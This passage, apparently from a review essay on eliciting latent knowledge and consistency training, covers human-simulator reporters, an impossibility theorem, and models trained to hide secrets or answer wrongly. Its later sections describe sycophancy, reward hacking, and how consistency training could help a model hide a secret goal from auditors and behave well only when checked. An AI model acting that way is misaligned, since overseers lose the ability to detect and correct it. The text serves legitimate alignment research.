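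Two very different reporters would do equally well in training. A direct translator works out the answer from the predictor's own variables. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator looks for the diamond among those points and reports that it is gone. A human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would believe, and it reports that the diamond is safe whenever that person would think so.

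If people answer every training question correctly, the two reporters give the same answers, and nothing in the data favors either. If people sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator does better in training because it copies the mistakes. Christiano and colleagues consider improving the labels by letting the person who planned the tampering label the video, and by using AI assistants to teach people more about the world. But a reporter could simulate these better-informed people too, and it would still be wrong wherever the predictor represented something they didn't understand.

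### Can consistency choose the honest reporter?

A human simulator processes each video separately, so its answers to different questions might be inconsistent. If two plans are nearly identical but the screen visibly tears in only one, the simulator reports tampering only in that one, which should make people suspicious.

Christiano and colleagues also give a statistical example. Suppose the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the thief. Some plans repeatedly access one location in the computer's memory, which raises the chance of tampering to 49%. People can see this feature of a plan but don't understand it, so they put the chance of tampering at 1%. The diamond looks safe about half the time under these plans, and to a person watching, tampering and a successful defense seem equally likely explanations. The simulator therefore reports each in about 25% of cases. It almost never reports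 both, because one explanation is enough. If the two were independent, both would happen about 6% of the time. The direct translator reports tampering in 49% of cases, a successful defense in 1% and both in about 0.5%, as independence predicts. A penalty for strange negative correlations would therefore favor the translator.

But a reporter could start with the simulated person's answers and then adjust them to remove any pattern that a checker would flag. This requires finding where people's expectations are wrong, and Christiano and colleagues point out that a model only twice as large as the human one might find enough of these errors without running the whole predictor. If the predictor were a trillion times larger than the human model, the reporter could run this small model many times and still use far less computation than a translator. They suspect that some way of cheating always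 exists, since otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth, but they don't regard their argument as conclusive.

Checks on paraphrase and negation are even easier to pass. A person fooled by the video would say that the diamond is still there and deny that anyone had moved it, however the question was worded, and so would a simulation of that person. The direct translator, which reports honestly, might do worse. For example, it might give a credence of 0.9 to "The diamond is gone" and 0.6 to "The diamond is no longer in the vault" because of how the predictor stores its information. If the human simulator gives 0.02 to both, penalizing the difference between wordings would favor the simulator, although its answers are much further from the truth.

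Christiano and colleagues thought the most promising approach was to ask why a reporter's answers are consistent. The translator's answers are consistent because the predictor's variables are, while the simulator's are consistent because it looked for a story that would explain the video. This seems like the right distinction, but they had no precise definition of a reason for consistency and described the idea as vague.

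### An impossibility theorem

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the problem with causal influence diagrams. These diagrams show facts that can vary, an agent's decisions and the agent's reward, with arrows for what influences what. An arrow from a fact to a decision means that the agent can see that fact when it decides. In the vault example, an arrow runs from the diamond's location to the camera picture, and arrows run from the picture to the agent's answer and to the evaluator's opinion. The reward depends on whether the answer matches that opinion. If the evaluator sees only the picture, the diamond's location can affect the reward only through the picture.

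The agent's answer is honest if no other answer is more probable according to the agent's own model of the world, given what it observes. That model may be wrong, so a football referee who wrongly believes that the linesmen have taken bribes can be honest and still make bad calls. The definition concerns best guesses, so an agent that says "yes" when asked whether the diamond is safe is honest whether its credence is 0.70 or 0.55.

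Proper scoring rules, which reward people for reporting their real credences, don't solve the problem because they require someone to know the true outcome. Friedl and colleagues add that ELK requires an agent that stays honest after training, when nobody is rewarding its answers.

Their main theorem is that no training strategy based only on feedback about behavior is certain to produce an honest agent if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in situations that training leaves out. Training might instead produce an evaluation simulator, a more general version of the human simulator, which gives whatever answer the evaluator would believe.

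| Situation | Is the diamond there? | What the evaluator believes | Honest answer | Evaluation simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: nothing happens | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training: a clumsy theft | No | No | No | No |
| After training: a theft behind a screen | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The proof has four steps:

1. Consider two goals an agent might have, giving the answer that is most likely to be true and giving the answer that the evaluator will believe.
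2. In every training situation the evaluator is right, so the same answers are best for both goals.
3. An agent with the second goal and an accurate model of the world therefore gets full reward in training.
4. A training strategy that is indifferent between agents with full reward may produce this one, and it will answer dishonestly in the first situation where the evaluator is wrong.

The result is worse if the evaluator also makes mistakes during training and the agent can learn to predict them. For example, if evaluators always mistake a certain glass copy for the diamond, every agent that maximizes its reward will report that the copy is the diamond.

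Much of the theorem's conclusion follows from the definition of "indifferent". Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it might produce either. An evaluation simulator gets full reward, so it follows almost immediately that an indifferent strategy might produce one. The theorem therefore shows that developers can't be certain an agent is honest just because their feedback was perfect. It doesn't estimate how likely a strategy is to produce an evaluation simulator, and ordinary training might in practice favor honest agents. It also doesn't rule out strategies that examine an agent's internals. The result doesn't depend on limits on computation, unlike the proof that no program can treat all provably equivalent sentences alike.

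### Aliases and unlimited reasoning

Friedl and colleagues assume that every variable has a unique name, that agents and developers share the same variables, and that agents use their models of the world optimally. These assumptions keep the mathematics simple, but they exclude most cases in which someone has two credences in what seems to be one claim.

Suppose the predictor expects a burglar known as Kestrel to be in the vault at noon. Kestrel is Dana Reed, one of the guards, but nothing in the predictor connects the two names. It gives a credence of 0.95 to "Kestrel will be in the vault at noon" and 0.05 to "Reed will be in the vault at noon". In the world, a single variable settles both claims. If the theory requires an agent to have the same variables as the world, it can't describe this predictor. If the theory allows the predictor two variables, then "no" is the honest answer when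 the owner asks whether Reed will be in the vault, although it leaves the owner dangerously misinformed.

Honesty then has to be relative to a name, just as Utterson's credences about Jekyll and Hyde were. Rewarding correct answers about Kestrel need not improve answers about Reed. If the owner knows who Kestrel is, the owner can say so in the question. A direct translator could also use the owner's knowledge to connect the names, though it would then be reporting a connection the predictor hadn't made. If neither the predictor nor anyone else has the information connecting the names, no elicitation method will produce it.

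The assumption about optimal reasoning causes a different problem. Suppose Kestrel sends an encrypted message through the vault's network, and the message and the public key determine the decoded text. Friedl and colleagues' agent has probabilities that already reflect the decoding, however long it would take, so the only honest answer to "What does the message say?" is the decoded text. If a real model worked on the message for a minute and gave its best guess, a wrong guess would count as dishonest. A better definition of honesty would use the probabilities that a model has worked out, or could work out in a stated time. The honest answer could then depend on whether the model had a second or an hour, or on how the question was worded, if one wording made the calculation easier.

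Feedback is still insufficient without these assumptions, because a bounded agent can do as well in training by simulating the evaluator as by being honest. But some other results become weaker. Friedl and colleagues prove that sufficiently capable agents with enough information are honest exactly when they are truthful. This doesn't hold for a bounded agent, which could know how to multiply 31 by 37 and honestly give the wrong product. A bounded agent might also be honest only because the evaluator's mistakes were too hard to predict.

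Christiano and colleagues considered penalizing a reporter's computing time, which might help to select the honest reporter. A human simulator has to reason through a person's model of the world, while a direct translator can reuse the predictor's work. But the penalty could favor the human simulator if the predictor had 10¹³ variables and the translator had to consult a large share of them to answer one question.

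### Four senses of latent knowledge

Without unlimited reasoning, the phrase "what the model knows" could mean at least four things:

- Stored: the information is in the model, and some procedure can recover it.
- Usable for this task: the information affects what the model does in the task at hand.
- Reportable now: the model gives the information when someone asks for it in a particular wording.
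- Derivable with more reasoning: the model could work out the information in a stated amount of time.

People can use information that they cannot report. A touch typist can hit the B key without looking but may be unable to say which letters are next to it. The typist can still work this out by pretending to type and watching their fingers.

Language models have similar gaps. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could supply nearly every fact that Calderon and colleagues tested when given the passage leading up to it, so the models had stored these facts. But the researchers count a fact as known only if a model is usually right on all four of their questions, which ask about the fact in both directions, with two wordings for each. By this standard, the two models could not recall 25% to 33% of the facts without reasoning. With reasoning, models recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could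 not recall directly.

*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) counts a fact as stored if at least one of 50 sampled answers is right, which is a much weaker test. The questions were about the identifiers of biomedical terms, where a lucky guess is unlikely. On an easier question, a model with a 2% chance of guessing correctly would pass 64% of the time, and on a yes-or-no question nearly any model would pass.

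Information can also guide a model's behavior while the model denies having it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever saying it. The word appeared nowhere in the training data or the prompt, so the model had to infer it from examples of hints. Some of the most effective ways to extract such secrets were simple, such as starting the model's reply with "My secret is:" and letting it continue. The model therefore reported the word under one prompt and not under another, which an access table can represent by putting the two prompts in different rows. Unlike the typist, who can't answer the question, this model had learned not to answer it.

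In the vault example, an elicitor should look for information that is usable for the task and make it reportable in any wording the owner might use. The predictor can foresee the faked video only by using information about the screen, so that information must contain the evidence of tampering. Christiano and colleagues' informal account of knowledge similarly involves a feature of the model's computation that improves the model's performance by tracking a fact.

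Stored information is too broad a target for elicitation, because a model trained on millions of books has stored ghost stories and outdated science too. An elicitor that could retrieve anything stored would often retrieve both a claim and its denial. Targeting only information the model can already report would be too narrow, since the model's owner can get that just by asking.

Derivable information has no natural limit, because with unlimited time it includes every theorem, but some of it is still worth having. If a minute of reasoning would show that a plan leaves the back door unlocked, the owner wants the model to do that reasoning, even if the door played no part in its prediction. The result wouldn't show that the model had withheld information, though. Calderon and colleagues found that models sometimes reach the right answer by reasoning when they don't seem to have stored the fact.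 Whether an answer was stored or derived matters much less for a scientific question, where the aim is a correct answer and not an account of what the model was doing.

Looking for information that a model uses will miss any harm that the model hasn't represented. Suppose the vault's fire extinguishers slowly damage the diamond in a way that no camera would ever show. Computing the damage wouldn't improve the predictor's forecasts of the camera footage, so the owner would have to prompt it to compute the extinguishers' effects.

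### Models that make mistakes for Bob

To test elicitation methods, researchers need models that give wrong answers even though they contain the right ones. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, made 96 such models by training eight on each of 12 tasks. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. For example, with Bob in the prompt, a model accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

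Mallen and colleagues trained linear probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. On Alice's prompts, the model always gives the correct answer, so a probe could learn to detect either the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give. This ambiguity is much like the one between the two reporters. In the middle layers, the probes mostly still tracked the correct answer on Bob's prompts.

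The researchers scored probes on a scale where 0% meant performing no better than a probe trained to give Bob's answers and 100% meant performing as well as a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method scored 89%, or 75% when trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones. On the hard questions, 0% corresponded to an AUC of 0.53 and 100% to 0.87, so a score of 75% was an AUC of about 0.79. Contrast-consistent search, which looks for answers that are coherent under negation, scored only 15% when trained on Alice's and Bob's prompts together. One likely reason is that Bob's answers can be as coherent as Alice's.

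These results are encouraging, but the vault case is harder. To make Bob's mistake in addition, a model has to work out the correct sum, so it isn't surprising that a probe can find it. That can't fully explain the probes' success, because they also did well on a task where Bob's answer depended only on whether a sentence contained a word such as "not". But every model had also learned to give Alice the correct answers, whereas the vault's predictor has never reported tampering to anyone.

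*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to reveal what the model knows, instead of training a separate program to interpret its activations. *MechELK* (2026) locates features that seem to carry latent knowledge, intervenes on them to check that they aren't just correlated with it, and then uses them to elicit the answer. It reports finding latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's output was wrong or evasive. Its causal check improves on ordinary probes, but it doesn't show whether that knowledge influenced the model's original answer or was merely stored.

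Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, accept that evaluators are flawed and tell the model about the flaws. They trained a model to judge one-digit sums, rewarded it to varying degrees for agreeing with users who were wrong, and stated in each prompt how easily the evaluator could be swayed. Afterward, they told the model that the evaluator couldn't be swayed, a description it had never seen in training. It then accepted 21.6% of wrong sums on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions.

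The method depends only on feedback, so the impossibility theorem gives no reason to expect it to work every time. In three of the nine training runs, which differed only in their random seeds, it failed to make the model less agreeable. The task was also much easier than the vault, because anyone can check a one-digit sum and, in part of the training range, the model already received more reward for rejecting a wrong answer than for agreeing with it.

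## Training models to be coherent

Ordinary training needs a right answer or a rater's verdict for each question, but a coherence norm needs only the logical relation between questions, so developers can use it to train a model on matters that nobody can check. For example, if a model gives credences of 0.70 and 0.55 to two wordings of the same claim about who directed *Fight Club*, a developer can see that they don't match without knowing who directed it. Training on coherence would compare the model's answers across prompts, which next-token training does not do.

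### From a norm to a training signal

Training adjusts a model's parameters in small steps to reduce a number called the loss. If p and q are a model's credences in two paraphrases, a developer can add the penalty λ(p − q)² to the loss, where λ sets how much agreement counts relative to the rest of the loss. The Fincher credences differ by 0.15, so they add 0.0225λ, and the penalty pushes the higher one down and the lower one up at each step. The penalty is zero whenever p and q are equal, whether both are 0.625, 1 or 0. Elazar and colleagues used a paraphrase-consistency loss in 2021, and Dragonevskiy names their work as a forerunner.

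Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, extend this idea to any group of related questions. They define a consistency function φ that takes the questions x₁, ..., xₙ and the model's answers y₁, ..., yₙ, and equals 0 if the answers fit together and −1 if they don't. Training then maximizes

ordinary score + λ × average of φ(x₁, ..., xₙ, y₁, ..., yₙ)

φ checks that the model gives the same answer to paraphrases and accepts exactly one of a claim and its negation. A program or another language model can run this check. In reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, φ is the reward for the whole group of answers. A simpler method is to sample many groups of answers, discard the inconsistent groups and train the model on the rest.

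Rewarding agreement between sampled answers can make a model overconfident. Suppose a model independently says "yes" to each of two paraphrases with probability a. Its answers agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², which is 0.58 if a is 0.7 and 1 if a is 1. A model with a well-founded credence of 0.7 can therefore get more reward by becoming certain. If a starts below one half, the same reward pushes it toward 0. The penalty on credences avoids this because the model states a probability, and two answers of 0.7 already agree.

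Andrews and Sarkar suggest using the guaranteed profit of a Dutch book as the reward. A standard optimization method computes this profit exactly for a whole set of stated probabilities, so it may be less noisy than a reward learned from ratings. They also think training could teach a model to reason through related questions before answering one, since GPT-OSS-120B was nearly coherent when it saw all the questions at once.

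### Labels that predict each other

Coherence can also produce the training data. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, start with a pre-trained model and a set of claims that nobody has labeled. Their method, internal coherence maximization, searches for the set of true-or-false labels D that maximizes

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

P(D) measures how well the labels predict each other. For each claim, the model is given all the other claims with their labels and assigns a probability to this claim's label. P(D) is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one arithmetic problem both being labeled correct. The constant α sets the relative weight of P(D) and I(D).

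One of their examples has four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. Logic requires only that each pair contain one true claim and one false one, which leaves four possible labelings. The choice among them has to come from the model's own sense of what "harmless" means.

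Checking every labeling is impossible for thousands of claims, so the search starts with about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time, repairing any contradiction this causes. It keeps changes that raise U and sometimes keeps one that lowers it, but less often as the search goes on.

Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3 models on the resulting labels. The models were 77.0% accurate at judging solutions to math problems (78.1% after training on correct labels) and 90.9% accurate at judging claims about common misconceptions (92.0% after training on correct labels). They were 68.0% accurate at judging which of two replies was more helpful and harmless, compared with 65.5% after training on crowd workers' labels. Wen and colleagues also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, using a reward model trained without human labels. On average, this assistant matched one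 trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on math and code.

These are strong results, but logical coherence contributed less to them than one would expect from the method's name. Wen and colleagues usually set α to 50 at first, and I(D) counts each contradictory pair twice, so a contradiction lowers U only as much as a 4% drop in the probability of one label does. They found that maximizing U alone left many contradictions, so the search repairs them separately. Without the logical checks, accuracy on misconceptions fell only moderately, but on the helpfulness task the method nearly always gave every claim the same label, which makes each label easy to predict from the others. The logical checks mainly prevented such uniform labelings, and the results otherwise depended on concepts the model already had.

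### Why train for consistency?

Pres and colleagues argue that some failures are hard to see when answers are checked one at a time. For example, a model might praise an essay to a user who likes it and criticize the same essay to a user who doesn't. Each reply might look reasonable alone, and the sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) is visible only when the replies are compared. They also argue that publicly available text is running out, and that judging whether two answers fit together is easier than producing the right ones.

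One objection to training for consistency is that it only moves the difficulty, because someone must still decide which questions are related and how. Pres and colleagues reply that these relations are often easier to state than the desired behavior itself. That is true of paraphrases and negations, but less so when a user's remark might be evidence about the answer. Pres and colleagues don't want models to be perfectly consistent, and they acknowledge that training for consistency could make a model too rigid when context should change its answer.

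*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes a principled way to choose the relations, based on representation theorems. These theorems show that behavior obeys certain axioms exactly when some well-defined objective could explain it. One of them, de Finetti's theorem, implies that if a set of credences allows no Dutch book, no further test of the same credences can reveal incoherence.

Similar theorems cover choices. Suppose a model has $10 to spend on apples and pears. When apples cost $1 and pears $2, it buys two apples and four pears. When the prices are reversed, it buys four apples and two pears. Both times it spent $10 on one basket when the other cost $8, so no stable preference that favors more fruit over less can explain both purchases. One of Andrews's penalties would be 0.2 here, because removing the conflict requires treating each budget as at least 20% smaller. Another penalty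 tests whether one set of beliefs and one set of preferences can jointly explain a model's investments.

Andrews recommends describing each formal problem in several ways and counts differences caused by the wording as violations. This extends the invariance norm from claims to decisions. The model should play one role throughout a set of questions, since it isn't clear that a weather forecaster and a novelist should agree. Andrews reports no training experiments, but cites a 2025 study by Chandak and colleagues in which rewarding a model for forecasts that came true also made its forecasts more coherent.

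### Experiments with a trader

Dragonevskiy trained small models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, against a trader who could bet on two claims at a time (the second level of local coherence). The trader's profit is |p(A) + p(not-A) − 1| / 2 when the two claims are a claim and its negation, and half the difference between the model's credences when they are the same claim in two formats. The main experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Before training, the trader's median profit on negations was 0.237, so the model's credences in a claim and its negation typically added up to about 0.47 more or less than 1.

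Every run included ordinary training on facts with known answers. Some runs added the trader's profit to the loss. A later set of runs also added an accuracy anchor, 0.5 × (p − t)², where t is 1 if a claim is true and 0 if it is false. The anchor applied to the claims the trader bet on whose truth was known.

| Training | Median profit on negations | Mean profit across formats | Accuracy on new facts | Accuracy on chains of comparisons |
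|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 | 55.3% | 73.0% |
| Facts only (10 runs) | 0.282 | 0.116 | 83.2% | 94.0% |
| Facts and trader (4 runs) | 0.003 | 0.043 | 78.9% | 70.4% |
| Facts, trader and anchor (10 runs) | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 84.8% | 91.4% |

Without the anchor, half the runs collapsed. Some ended with a credence of 0.5 in everything, and others with extreme credences that were consistent with each other but had little to do with the truth. With the anchor, eight of the ten runs met the standard for stability Dragonevskiy had set in advance, and one of the other two missed it by one percentage point. The anchor may not explain all of the improvement, because those ten runs also used a weaker penalty, and Dragonevskiy kept the version of each model that did best on separate validation questions. However, four anchored runs with the original penalty also did well.

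Another experiment removed the trader but kept the anchor. Median profit on negations was 0.118, compared with 0.282 for training on facts alone, but profit across formats was no lower than with facts alone. The anchor therefore helps with negation, but agreement between formats required the trader.

At 7 billion parameters, the same method cut the profit on negations from 0.118 to zero, but accuracy on facts fell to 51.3% in one of four runs. This did not happen in four exploratory runs with a weaker penalty or a stronger anchor, but four runs are too few to show how reliable the fix is.

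Low incoherence is also hard to interpret at this size. Even before this training, the 7-billion-parameter model was almost certain of nearly every answer, and its median profit within a single format was 0.0001. When all credences are close to 0 or 1, any pair is either almost perfectly coherent or almost completely incoherent, so a median near zero shows only that most pairs were coherent. On questions about which of two rivers is longer, the model was nearly certain of answers that contradicted each other, and its median profit was 0.482, close to the maximum of 0.5.

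### Dogmatic or uninformative models

A model can satisfy a coherence penalty by becoming certain of everything or by committing to nothing. Both happened in Dragonevskiy's collapsed runs. The models in those runs were also trained for accuracy on a separate set of facts, so that training isn't enough to prevent collapse.

Scoring the same claims for accuracy works better because squared error penalizes both collapse to certainty and collapse to 0.5. Suppose a model is right about 80% of some claims and can't tell which ones it has wrong. If it is certain of every answer, its average squared error is 0.20. If it gives every answer a credence of 0.5, the error is 0.25. A credence of 0.8 gives 0.16, the lowest error it can get by giving every answer the same credence. The score is therefore best when the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

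This requires known answers, which are missing for the questions where label-free training would be most useful. Held-out questions, which play no part in training, can still reveal a collapse. They should include some whose answers the model can't know, such as questions about invented places and people. SmolLM3-3B, another small model that Dragonevskiy measured, was much more confident about real places and people, as it should be.

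Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues ran a similar check in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), mixing solutions to math problems with political value judgments. A good method should be confident about the math and uncommitted about the politics. None of the methods they tested performed reliably across all of their challenges, including this one.

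### Coherently wrong models

Coherence can't by itself remove a false belief, and training a model to answer paraphrases the same way can make it give the wrong answer more often. If a model answers two paraphrases of a yes-or-no question independently, and is right 30% of the time on each, its answers agree with probability 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58. Always giving the wrong answer would raise this to 1.

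A similar effect has occurred in models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven kinds of consistency training to 108 such models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Some models had learned to confirm users' wrong answers, for example that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8 (it is 6). This sycophancy fell in only 25% of runs. Reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, fell in 63%, and broad misbehavior learned from narrow harmful data fell in 72%.

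Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy persists because it is consistent. The sycophantic replies followed a fixed pattern of agreement and praise, whereas the reward hacking varied a lot. A control experiment supports part of this explanation. When they retrained models on one of the models' own answers to each question, without selecting or revising any, reward hacking still fell but sycophancy did not rise. So the rise in sycophancy seems to come from selection and revision, while the drop in reward hacking may have little to do with consistency.

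Unsupervised methods can also find a consistent pattern other than truth. Canavan and colleagues tested such methods on public statements labeled for both factual accuracy and political leaning. Most methods sorted the statements by political leaning even when the prompt asked about accuracy. The methods included a variant of internal coherence maximization that needs less compute and had produced labels about as accurate as the original's in earlier work.

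*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) defends these methods on the grounds that the model has already learned from an enormous amount of text before the search for coherent answers begins, which limits the coherent answers it rates as likely. Under the paper's theorem, such methods succeed if what the model has learned is a good approximation to the process that generates the data. This explains why Wen and colleagues' method works on common misconceptions. The theorem offers less reassurance about subjects where the training text is mostly wrong, or where the model picks up some other pattern first.

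Accuracy training helps if it is strong enough. In the example with 30% right answers, suppose each right answer also earns a bonus w and agreement earns λ. A small increase in the share of right answers then changes the expected reward at a rate of 2w − 0.8λ, so training favors the truth only if w is more than 0.4λ. The order of training also matters. Consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 percentage points in Africa and Mani's base Llama models but barely changed it in versions already trained with human feedback. Africa and Mani recommend correcting stable faults before consistency training and testing for them again afterward.

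When nobody knows the answers to some questions, developers can train and test only on easier ones and hope the results carry over. Canavan and colleagues found that training on easy questions didn't reliably solve the problem, and combining it with unsupervised methods helped only partly.

### More consistent liars

An auditor can sometimes catch a model lying by finding contradictions in its answers. Suppose a model has a secret goal and admits it in response to 10% of the ways of wording a question about it. An auditor who tries ten wordings at random has about a 65% chance of getting at least one admission. Two answers to randomly chosen wordings agree 82% of the time, and the model could raise this to 100% by never admitting the goal. Rewarding agreement would therefore train the model to hide the goal better.

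So far this worry rests on argument rather than experiment. Africa and Mani didn't test deceptive models, though they expect deception to be a coherent failure, as sycophancy was. Pres and colleagues discuss a more general version, in which making a model consistent across many situations may encourage it to form a picture of itself, including how people train and test it. A model with bad aims could use that picture to behave well whenever it expected someone to check.

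They answer that consistency training can also cover what a model says about itself. If its descriptions have to match its behavior, deception becomes harder to sustain, and a model trained to explain itself faithfully might report its intentions. This is plausible when the checks include the behavior a deceptive model would hide. If they don't, a model that lies about its goal and hides its pursuit of that goal during checks gets the same reward as an honest one.

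Accuracy training could break this tie when researchers know what the model is hiding. They could plant a goal in a test model, reward truthful answers about it, and test whether the model also answers truthfully about goals they left out of training.

Held-out contradictions are a weaker safeguard, because coherence can spread beyond the examples used in training. When Dragonevskiy tested another small model, Phi-3.5-mini, on a phrase for "not" that it had never seen in training, the median profit was 0.0052, compared with 0.126 for versions trained without the trader. Such spread would also remove some of the contradictions an auditor had held back for testing. Auditors who use held-out checks therefore also need independent evidence, such as a record of what the model did. The most direct test would be to take a model with a planted secret, train it for consistency, and measure whether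 auditors and lie detectors catch it less often than before.
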